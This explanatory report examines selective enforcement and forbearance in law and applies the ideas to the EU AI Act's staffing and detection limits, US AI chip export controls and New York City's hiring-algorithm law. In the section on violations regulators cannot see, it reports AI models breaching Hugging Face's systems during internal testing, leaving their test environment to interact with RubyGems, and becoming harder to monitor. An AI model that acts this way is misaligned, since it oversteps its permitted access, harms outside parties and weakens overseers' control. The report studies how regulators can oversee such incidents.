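# Selective enforcement and deliberate forbearance in AI rules under limited state capacity

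## Enforcement, state capacity and forbearance

Governments rarely enforce a law against everyone who breaks it, sometimes because police officers, inspectors and regulators lack the staff and sometimes because they, or the politicians above them, choose not to. Political scientists have studied how officials decide which violations to pursue in fields such as street trading, squatting, taxation and labour law. The same choices now arise in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), where many laws impose more duties than the responsible authorities can check.

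Authorities can fail to act for very different reasons. Suppose a police officer sees a vendor selling goods on a city pavement without a licence. The officer knows the rule and has the power to clear the pavement, but does nothing. A photograph by the political scientist Alisha Holland, which accompanies the abstract of her article *Forbearance*, shows such a scene in Santa Marta, Colombia. Now suppose a company releases an AI model without the risk assessment that the law requires before release. No authority has asked for the assessment, and nothing about the product reveals that it is missing.

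A count of penalties would show zero for both. But the officer decided not to penalize the vendor, while there may be no official who knows that the company's case needs a decision. Hiring more inspectors might change a good deal for the company, but hiring more police would probably change little for the vendor.

### From a written duty to a paid penalty

Enforcing a duty through sanctions takes five steps: detection, investigation, decision, penalty and collection. A case can stop at any of them.

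Detection means that someone in authority learns of a possible violation. Officials can detect street vending by walking down the street. Squatting is nearly as visible. In the Princeton University interview *Forbearance as Redistribution*, Holland described Latin American officials who monitor new land invasions on Google Earth images, after which politicians have to decide what to do. A missing risk assessment can't be seen this way. An authority will find the gap only if it asks for the document, an employee or customer reports the company, or visible harm prompts a closer look.

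To turn a suspicion into evidence, investigators need the legal power to demand documents, the time to read them and enough skill to judge whether they satisfy the duty. This makes a bad assessment harder to pursue than a missing one. In *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, a study of why formal rules in Latin America so often fail to change behaviour, Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019) explain that enforcement at this stage can fail simply because governments have too few trained inspectors, or pay and equip them so poorly that nobody carries out the orders.

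Even with proof of a violation, an official has to decide whether to charge, warn, negotiate or drop the case. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's legal freedom to decide which violations to pursue and how hard. Courts and juries can then undo the official's decision. Every southern US state had a law against duelling by the 1820s. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo recount in *The Political Origins of Institutional Weakness* that prosecutors rarely charged duellists, and when they did, judges and juries were unwilling to apply the law. Many of these prosecutors, judges and jurors shared the culture of honour that these laws were meant to end.

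A penalty can also fail to change behavior even when it is imposed. France's parity law of 2000 required parties to field equal numbers of male and female candidates or pay a fine, which the larger parties could afford. One conservative party leader explained, "We prefer to pay fines than lose elections!" Other fines may be impossible to collect. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, notes that poor households that steal electricity may be "judgment proof", meaning that they own too little for a court to seize. Collection is also a problem when a company has no assets in the country that fines it.

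Small losses at each enforcement step compound. If, purely for illustration, four in five cases survive each of five steps, only about 33% of violations (0.8⁵) end in a payment, even though each step works most of the time. If officials detect only one violation in twenty and the later steps are unchanged, the share falls to about 2%. A fine of €1 million then costs the average violator roughly €20,000, which may be less than the price of complying. Perfecting every later step would raise the share only to 5%, so when breaches of a duty leave no visible trace, the detection rate limits how many can end in a payment.

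Other companies respond to what they believe these odds are. General deterrence is the effect that sanctioning one party has on the behaviour of others, and it is the main reason a regulator that acts against few violators may still influence many.

State capacity here means the staff, money, skills, information and legal powers a government has to carry out its rules. It can vary from one law to another within the same country. Holland points out that states with equal capabilities can take on different regulatory loads, and that some struggle with routine work but still manage the occasional crackdown. Brinks and colleagues add that capacity depends on how hard people resist. During Prohibition the United States, a strong state, spent heavily on enforcement and still failed to stop Americans from making and drinking alcohol. A wealthy government can therefore have limited capacity to enforce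 a particular law if the law is new, technical and broad, and the people it binds know far more than the people who check them.

### The definition of forbearance

Holland defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". A case must satisfy all three parts of this definition.

The first is capacity, because forbearance can occur only where the state could plausibly find the means to punish the offence. Holland calls non-enforcement without that capacity weak enforcement.

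Holland calls intention the most critical part of forbearance, meaning that a political actor chooses not to enforce the law. Her example is President Barack Obama's suspension in 2012 of the deportation of young people who had entered the United States illegally as children. Immigration authorities had the budget and agents to deport them and were legally required to do so, so the suspension reflected a policy preference. However, an agency that can deport any given person may still be unable to deport everyone. In that case, an order to spare one group is also a decision about where to direct limited effort. AI regulators are likely to face this mixture of policy preference and limited capacity often.

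Revocability means that the state keeps the right to enforce and that offenders believe it might. For example, the next president could reverse Obama's order. An amnesty, a pardon or legalisation does not count as forbearance because the state gives up its right to punish. Prolonged neglect does not count either, because officials have stayed away from an area for so long that they could not readily start enforcing there. In Holland's account, politicians who forbear maintain the information and procedures that would let them change course.

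This last condition matters for the company with the missing assessment. If an authority keeps no record of which companies owe an assessment and has never worked out how to demand one, its inaction resembles neglect more than forbearance, even if its officials describe it as a light touch.

### Incapacity, bribery, repeal and laws passed for show

Of these, incapacity is the hardest to tell apart from forbearance from the outside, since both produce idle officials and unpunished violations. To separate them, researchers can look for cases where enforcement fell even though resources grew, as Holland reports of policing in Bogotá in *Why all the illegal street vending*. But incapacity may itself be a choice, so evidence that an agency lacks capacity now doesn't rule out that someone intended it. Holland warns that governments can withdraw resources as a way of not enforcing the law. Brinks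 and colleagues add that today's capacity reflects earlier investment, so when a government leaves an agency weak year after year, there is reason to doubt that it ever wanted the law to work. They cite research linking status inequalities in India and the US South to deliberate efforts by higher-status groups to weaken the state.

Forbearance is a position that the government itself takes, sometimes openly, towards a whole class of people, regardless of how they vote. A police officer who takes a vendor's money and ignores a violation has privately sold a decision that belonged to the government. The distinction is less clear higher up the hierarchy. In *Forbearance* (2016), Holland argues that politicians withhold sanctions to gain votes and also "rents", meaning bribes and similar private gains. In the Princeton University interview, she said that where the rich tend to break a law, such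 as a tax code, politicians may want bribes or campaign contributions in return for leniency. A minister who spares an industry in exchange for donations is forbearing in Holland's sense and may also be corrupt. To distinguish forbearance from corruption like the police officer's, a researcher therefore needs to know who made the decision as well as whether money changed hands.

Forbearance, unlike repeal, leaves the legal duty in place. Governments sometimes prefer it because it attracts less attention. During the 1990s, according to Brinks and colleagues, Latin American governments that wanted more flexible labour markets relaxed enforcement of labour laws but kept the laws on the books. Non-enforcement can also protect a law from repeal. In Argentina's 2018 debate on abortion, supporters of the ban argued that reform was unnecessary because no women were punished. The difference between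 forbearance and repeal matters most to those breaking the law. Holland told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that forbearance leaves violators "vulnerable to the whims of politicians", who could change their stance at any point. A company that relies on a regulator's silence is in a similar position, because it is still breaking the law and a new government may decide to enforce it.

Lawmakers sometimes pass laws they never mean to enforce. Levitsky and Murillo (2010), in *Variación en la fortaleza institucional*, sort formal rules by enforcement (how far people follow the rule in practice or face a high risk of punishment) and stability (how well the rule survives time and changes in power). Much theory about institutions assumes that both are high, but Levitsky and Murillo look at the other combinations, especially rules that remain law for decades while everyone ignores them. Mexico's constitution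 of 1917 required fair elections, and the ruling party disregarded the requirement for much of the century. They suggest that the conflict from enforcing it might have threatened the regime, so the rule lasted partly because nobody enforced it. Politicians write such rules when their real aims differ from their stated ones and they want legitimacy at home or abroad.

Brinks and colleagues use the term "window dressing" for institutions whose creators do not want them enforced. Their example is Brazil's environmental regulations of the 1980s and early 1990s, which were impressive on paper and in many cases unenforced. In what they call forbearance, lawmakers may have wanted real change, but the local politicians or bureaucrats who have to carry out the law later decline to do so. Whether the lawmakers provided inspectors, powers and a budget can help tell the two apart, but not conclusively,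 because some legislators pass laws that they expect people to break for years, in the hope of shifting social norms. Brinks and colleagues call these aspirational laws, a category they take from research on Mexican legislation against violence towards women. A later government can also decide to enforce a dormant law.

A law can have little effect even when everyone obeys it. Brinks and colleagues therefore measure an institution's strength as the difference between the outcome with a rule and the outcome there would have been without it. If 30 of 100 AI developers would assess their models anyway, and 60 do so under a law that binds all 100, the law's strength is 30 companies, or 43% of the 70 it set out to change. A narrower law that bound only 35 companies, including those same 30, would change the behaviour of just five if all 35 complied, but that would be 100% of its target. Brinks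 and colleagues prefer the absolute figure because a law can score a high percentage by attempting little. On this measure, a compliance rate is poor evidence that a law works unless someone has estimated what companies would have done without it.

"Insignificant" rules are at the far end, with *S* close to zero even at full compliance. Several Latin American countries require consultation with indigenous communities before mining or drilling begins, but in Mexico, Peru and elsewhere the laws give those communities no power to stop a project. One researcher cited by Brinks and colleagues found that all 66 consultations over such projects in Bolivia, Mexico and Peru ended in approval, though another scholar reads the Bolivian record more favourably, and some communities in Colombia have won a veto. A duty to write an AI risk assessment could be similarly insignificant if a company may release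 the model whatever the assessment finds, and more enforcement would not change that.

### Selection when duties exceed resources

An authority that oversees 1,000 companies and can complete 20 full investigations a year would need fifty years to investigate each company once. It therefore has to practise selective enforcement, which means pursuing some violators and not others who broke the same rule. The term is neutral and applies both to an authority that starts with the most dangerous systems and to one that starts with its minister's enemies.

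An authority may pass over a company because it lacks capacity or because it has chosen forbearance. The difference shows in what officials would do with one more investigator. Capacity is the limit if they would open the next case on the list. If they would still leave a certain kind of company alone, they are forbearing towards it, and a larger budget will not change that.

Brinks and colleagues doubt that limited capacity and political choice can ever be cleanly separated as reasons for selective enforcement. In principle, they write, a short-staffed state chooses targets according to its priorities, but in practice officials also weigh whom they want to reward or punish and how much trouble a target can cause. They draw on research by Matthew Amengual and Eduardo Dargent, who compared enforcement across industries in three countries. In Lima, where the construction industry's own chamber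 supported enforcement, officials cracked down on illegal building. In Bolivia, they tolerated violations by gold-mining cooperatives allied with the governing party. In the Argentine province of Córdoba, they applied safety rules on construction sites, where unions were strong, but ignored flagrant violations in brick-making, where workers had little power. Pressure from organised groups tends to determine what an agency enforces when it has not set its own priorities.

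More money does not end selective enforcement. *The Legitimacy Trap*, an interview study of street vending in San Francisco's Mission District, found that differences among vendors shaped enforcement even where state capacity was strong.

The useful questions about an overstretched regulator are who selects its targets, by what criteria and how openly. The selector may be a legislature, a minister, an agency head or a single inspector. Argentina's national law against deforestation gave provinces wide discretion over which forests to protect and what counted as a violation, and enforcement was weaker where large landowners were most powerful. The criteria may be the seriousness of the harm, the ease of proof, the number of complaints or politics. Enforcement is politicised when officials choose targets for political gain, loyalty or punishment rather than for harm or seriousness. Holland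 quotes a saying ascribed to the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas: "For my friends, everything; for my enemies, the law." For decades, Latin American anti-corruption laws tended to be enforced against the government's rivals and officials who had already lost power.

Forbearance varies in openness as much as in its criteria. Obama put his policy in writing, where voters and the next president could see it. Holland contrasts it with verbal instructions not to deploy the police against rioters in India, which are far harder for an outsider to find or contest. But a regulator that announces which violations it will ignore also tells companies which duties they can skip.

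## How far AI duties exceed what regulators can check

The European Union's AI Act covers products as different as customer-service chatbots and the largest AI models, and officials have disclosed how many staff they have to enforce part of it. We can therefore roughly estimate the gap between the law's duties and its regulators' resources. Staff numbers capture only part of that gap, because regulators can also lack technical skill or information about what companies are doing. For AI, the lack of information is probably the hardest to fix.

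### Who enforces the AI Act

The Act splits enforcement between Brussels and the EU's 27 member states. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. The AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission, has sole authority over general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. Marcelin's examples include OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. Providers of these models must document them. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, for instance to public security, its provider must also evaluate it and assess those risks.

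Member states are mostly responsible for overseeing AI systems, the finished products that people and businesses use. Each country must name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The country must also name a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale.

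The AI Office could only engage informally with model providers until 2 August 2026, but since then it has been able to compel them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The Office can demand documents. If these leave questions open, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

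The boundary between national and EU supervision is not always clear. Suppose a bank builds an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little oversight, on a model it buys from OpenAI. A national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model, but a failure could come from either or from their interaction. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that such agents complicate the division of responsibility and could delay intervention. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, would make the AI Office the sole supervisor where one company provides both the model and the system, and for AI built into very large online platforms. This would settle some disputes over jurisdiction, but Christoph points out that it would also give a small office more work.

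### How many people the AI Office has

In July 2026, a Commission official gave the journalist Joana Soares the most detailed breakdown of the Office's staff: 145 people in six teams, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That same week, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit employed more than 40. In September the New York Times put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Rounding and turnover could explain these differences,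 so the figures are not evidence that the unit grew over the summer.

The Office may gain 38 more staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described this expansion as already under way, but according to Soares, the Commission had proposed the additional posts and their allocation still depended on the EU's budget for 2027.

Outside groups want considerably more staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech business site, attributes the same target to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. The target is about four times the size of the safety team and a little more than twice the size of the safety and compliance teams combined (72 people). If the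 EU approved all 38 new posts and assigned them to those two teams, they would have 110 people, 50 short of the target.

The figure of 160 is also a judgement by groups that favour stricter enforcement. It isn't based on a known number of violations, and nobody can calculate the right staffing level without at least a rough estimate of that number.

### National authorities that do not yet exist

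Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, Marcelin found that the Commission's list of national contact points, which companies and other governments are supposed to approach first, had entries for only eight of the 27 countries.

Appointments have progressed since, though the available counts measure different things. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, found that nine countries had named both a market surveillance and a notifying authority. Another twelve had named one, announced a choice or drafted a law, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed neither. Germany's Federal Network Agency has since taken over market surveillance and complaint handling under a law in force from 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.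 If the final German law also kept the draft's choice of notifying authority, ten countries have now made both appointments.

Even the status of a single country can be hard to establish. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as complete and cites a national law that made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating authority from August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor. The law is more specific evidence than a newspaper's summary, but the conflicting accounts might reasonably have confused someone in Denmark who wanted to report a violation.

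Counts of AI authorities can overstate how much regulators are able to check. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies with duties under the Act, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, across the EU and three neighbouring countries. Some were missing from the Commission's own lists, so those lists understate progress, but 12 of the 72 entries lacked a primary source such as a law or decree. The law firm CMS counts far more in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, and considers that governments met their duty to notify the Commission. Its total presumably includes the many bodies that already check the safety of ordinary products. A toy-safety inspectorate, for example, can become legally responsible for AI in toys without hiring anyone who understands AI.

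The Act requires governments to give these authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. A government that falls short is therefore breaking the law it is supposed to enforce, and the European Commission has to decide how to respond. The Commission stated that it may open formal infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline for naming an authority, but this wording leaves it free to wait.

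### Skill is scarcer than posts

New posts help only if the Office can fill them with people who understand the models. A company might report that it tested its model for the ability to help with cyberattacks and found little cause for concern. The model may be safe, or the testers may have given up too early or used weak methods. Someone at the regulator has to know enough about such tests to tell the difference.

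Few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced AI models, and AI companies can pay them well. Christoph describes the Office's safety unit as small and the pool of qualified independent experts as "thinner still", which makes it harder to fill the gap with outside expertise. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly conclude that overseeing AI agents requires technical depth and costly investment that governments struggle to provide.

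Governments also compete with each other for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compared the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute began with £100 million and the Office with €46.5 million, and the institute's founders had freed it from many civil-service procedures. At least two of the Office's staff had moved there within a year, which is a small sample but about 5% of a unit of about 40 specialists.

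The Office has some of the expertise it needs. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the Office's safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supported the Office's parent department in the Commission. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. National authorities may find recruitment harder. Finland, for example, has spread the work among existing bodies, including its energy and medicines regulators. Their inspectors have valuable knowledge of the industries that use AI, but each body would need at least some AI expertise of its own or quick access to someone else's.

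### Violations that nobody outside can see

Even an authority with enough capable staff would still need to learn that something had gone wrong. Developers train models on computers they own or rent, test the models internally and may let employees use them for months before customers get access. Customers see only the released product, so they can't tell whether the company skipped a safety test during training, ignored an alarming result or gave an unreleased model more access to internal systems than the company's risk assessment allowed.

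Violations inside an AI company, unlike those in street vending, usually come to light only if the company discloses them. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. In a statement quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official disputed this, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed incidents of its own, had informed the Commission privately before the news became public. In both accounts the EU learned of the breach from the company, though they disagree about when.

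It was also unclear whether the Act covered the breach, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But the Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori explained that experts still disagree because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. A company could use that argument to contest a demand for its testing records.

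The Act tries to compensate for what regulators can't see by requiring companies to report serious incidents. But regulators have the same difficulty checking compliance with this reporting duty as with the duties it is meant to support. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about another incident, in May 2026, when its models left their testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. Until that incident became known, the missing report would have looked to the Commission as if OpenAI had nothing to report.

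According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, companies may not always be able to see what their own systems are doing, and a regulator that relies on company records would miss the same things.

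Regulators need to know how a developer decides what "safe" means for its model, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that these choices shape a model's safety but that providers do not have to disclose them as choices. An official can read an accurate report in full without learning that the company considered a stricter test and decided against it. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such decisions visible without telling companies how to make them.

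Hiring alone would do little to close the gap between AI duties and what regulators can check, because extra investigators help only until the AI Office can pursue every violation it knows about. Skilled staff can uncover some others by demanding records, noticing inconsistencies and testing models directly. However, testing a released model mainly shows what it can do now, and much less about what happened during its development or about models that the company uses internally and never sells.

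Finding the rest requires information from inside companies. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams in the leading laboratories. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and how much computing power companies use. All of these measures would cost money, but unlike a larger team of document reviewers, they address detection directly.

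### Export controls on AI chips

Chips should be easier to supervise than training runs because they are physical objects that have to cross a border. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses sensitive exports and investigates violations, has a similar problem of scale. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024, and it employed roughly 500 to 600 people. American companies export about $2 trillion of goods a year, so the bureau had around one dollar for every $10,000 of exports.

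That ratio is crude. Most exports need no licence, so the bureau's task is smaller than the ratio suggests. But US controls also cover many American-designed chips that are made in Taiwan and resold between foreign countries, and those sales don't appear in American export figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. They also noted that the bureau had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. The width of their estimate shows how little is known about where chips go after the first buyer.

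Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in a data centre abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To enforce it, the bureau has to know who is renting the computers and how much they use. Customs officers cannot help, because only data crosses a border. The evidence is in the customer records of data-centre operators, many of them outside the United States, and a customer can hide its nationality by renting through an intermediary. The rule closes a gap in the law, but the bureau already struggled to track chip shipments, and rentals are harder to detect.

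### Few developers, many users

There is a good argument that the AI Office is better placed than its headcount suggests, because only a few companies build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the Act's powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on those companies. The numbers make this plausible. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests, which went to more than 30 providers, to 24 August 2026. The Office has roughly one safety specialist per provider, a ratio few inspectorates can match, and only some of those providers have models that pose systemic risks.

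Closer monitoring is also more feasible when there are only a few companies. The EU could conceivably place a permanent team in each of five or six laboratories, whereas no government could do so for every business that uses AI. Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks, where recent incidents have provided plenty of evidence, but warned that this should not mean neglecting biological and loss-of-control risks merely because they have produced no visible warning yet. A small team that follows the headlines will tend to neglect those risks.

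None of this helps much with the rest of the Act. Lawmakers have put off most high-risk rules until December 2027 or later, but even before then, businesses that use AI have to label deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions. 高 gives the example of a shop whose cameras analyse customers' expressions to target advertising at them. The shop must put up a notice. An inspector could check for the notice in a minute, but neither the inspector nor the customers can tell by looking at a camera whether it analyses faces or only records them.

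Officials also need time to check whether an exception applies. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI lapses where this is "obvious", and the labelling rules are looser for evidently satirical or artistic deepfakes. Soares quotes Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, as saying that a post can be obvious satire where it first appears but no longer be obvious when someone shares it elsewhere. Officials would have to look at the context of each case across thousands of businesses, and in some countries the responsible authority is new. AI Founders, writing for Czech readers, concluded that a company's main risk in the short term is a complaint, and that a random audit is much less likely.

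## Enforcement that waits for complaints: New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144, a New York City AI law, requires employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias and to publish the results. Since July 2023, the city has enforced it mainly by responding to complaints, but almost nobody reported a suspected violation in the law's first two years.

### From the duty to the fine

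The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or promotion. Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. They must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and what it will assess.

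The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's, a figure called the impact ratio. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

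Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. According to DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first ranks applicants mainly by their score, so it needs an audit, while the second doesn't because it gives the score the same weight as education and experience. Nobody outside the second bank can check how much its recruiters rely on the score. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers they can properly consider themselves outside the law if human managers play the predominant role.

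An applicant who suspects a violation can complain online or through 311, the city's information line. The department's guide asks for details of the job, any notice the applicant received, an explanation of the suspected violation, and the name and type of the tool. An applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know the tool's name or type. If the complaint is about discrimination rather than a missing audit or notice, the department passes it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

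Officials can seek a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so using one tool without an audit every day for a year could cost between about $182,000 and $546,500. The law provides no compensation for the applicant.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information a determined applicant could find. For *Null Compliance* (2024), they recruited 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices from 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample reflects professional jobs better than work in shops or warehouses.

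The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed after someone applied. When the researchers contacted the employers to check for mistakes, 26 replied. Two supplied audits that the search had missed, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

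Those 23 may have been right. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is a violation or means that the rule does not apply. An employer with no visible audit might not use a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers to keep private. It might also have posted the documents where the students didn't look, or told candidates by email.

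The researchers could therefore count employers that visibly complied, but not employers that broke the law. If only the 18 employers with published audits used covered tools, compliance with the audit duty would be perfect. If 200 employers used covered tools, only 9% had posted an audit that anyone could find. The search would have found the same 18 reports in both cases. The 5% figure is a share of all employers in the sample, and nobody knows how many of them had a duty to publish. Even some of the 18 may have had no such duty. One published its audit with a disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

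The European Commission was in a similar position over OpenAI's missing incident report until the incident became public. But an unaudited hiring tool can run for years without causing such a noticeable incident.

### What the published audits leave out

Employers also have a reason to withhold unfavourable audits, because a low impact ratio on a company's website could help someone sue it for discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An employer that doesn't publish an audit faces no penalty unless the department finds out.

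The published results suggest that employers may be withholding bad ones. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The difference doesn't prove withholding, because employers with better tools may simply be more willing to have them audited.

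Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours assembling a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*. It contained 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central register, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The collection included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report the researchers cite. The gap between the two figures does not measure how many companies are breaking the law, because some of that software may not meet the city's definition.

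Many audits also lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and rejects 30 people who did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the tool advanced 45 of 130 women, or about 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. An official who confirms that an employer has posted an audit may still know little about whether its tool discriminates.

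### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors called the system "ineffective". They phoned 311 with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits.

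The department received two complaints about hiring tools during the period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report. This low count is consistent with the department's 2024 statement to Columbia News Service, reported in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, that it had received none.

Misrouted calls can explain only part of the low number of complaints. If both recorded complaints came by phone, and real callers were misrouted as often as the auditors were, there would have been about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people. Most applicants who had grounds for a complaint probably never tried to make one.

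The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the independence of the companies' bias auditors and the data those auditors used. No tribunal has tested these suspicions, and several may concern the same company. But department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have supplied technical expertise.

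This result is more worrying because all 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. An employer that had ignored the law completely would not have been on either list.

### Lack of capacity or chosen leniency

The department blamed a lack of resources. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the mayoral administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources to close this gap. The New York City Comptroller's earlier *Audit Report on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection’s Enforcement* noted that the department also licensed and regulated nearly 80,000 businesses in 55 industries.

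However, Mayuga also described an "education-first approach" meant to maintain a culture of compliance. This sounds more like a policy of leniency, although an agency short of money might choose education because it costs less than investigation. The department held public briefings on the law before enforcement began and sent information to business associations and community groups. The state auditors found that it did little to publicise the law after that. It was capable of much more outreach. citymeetings.nyc's *DCWP's education and outreach efforts* (2025) reports that Mayuga told the Council the department had held 259 events for workers in the past year, reaching 34,000 people.

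The department's response to the audit is better evidence of what it wanted to do. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified, though it left open the possibility of reviewing some. A staff shortage could explain why an agency doesn't look for new cases, but it is a weaker excuse for turning down cases that someone else has already found.

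The department argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This argument is weak because of null compliance. Officials who wait for complaints from people who cannot see violations will have little evidence, however common the violations are.

The law also probably did not prevent the department from looking for violations. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no proactive investigatory powers, but the state auditors concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively. The law's text creates no new power to search a company's records, but it does not require officials to wait for a complaint. Officials need no special powers to visit an employer's website and check the date of its last audit.

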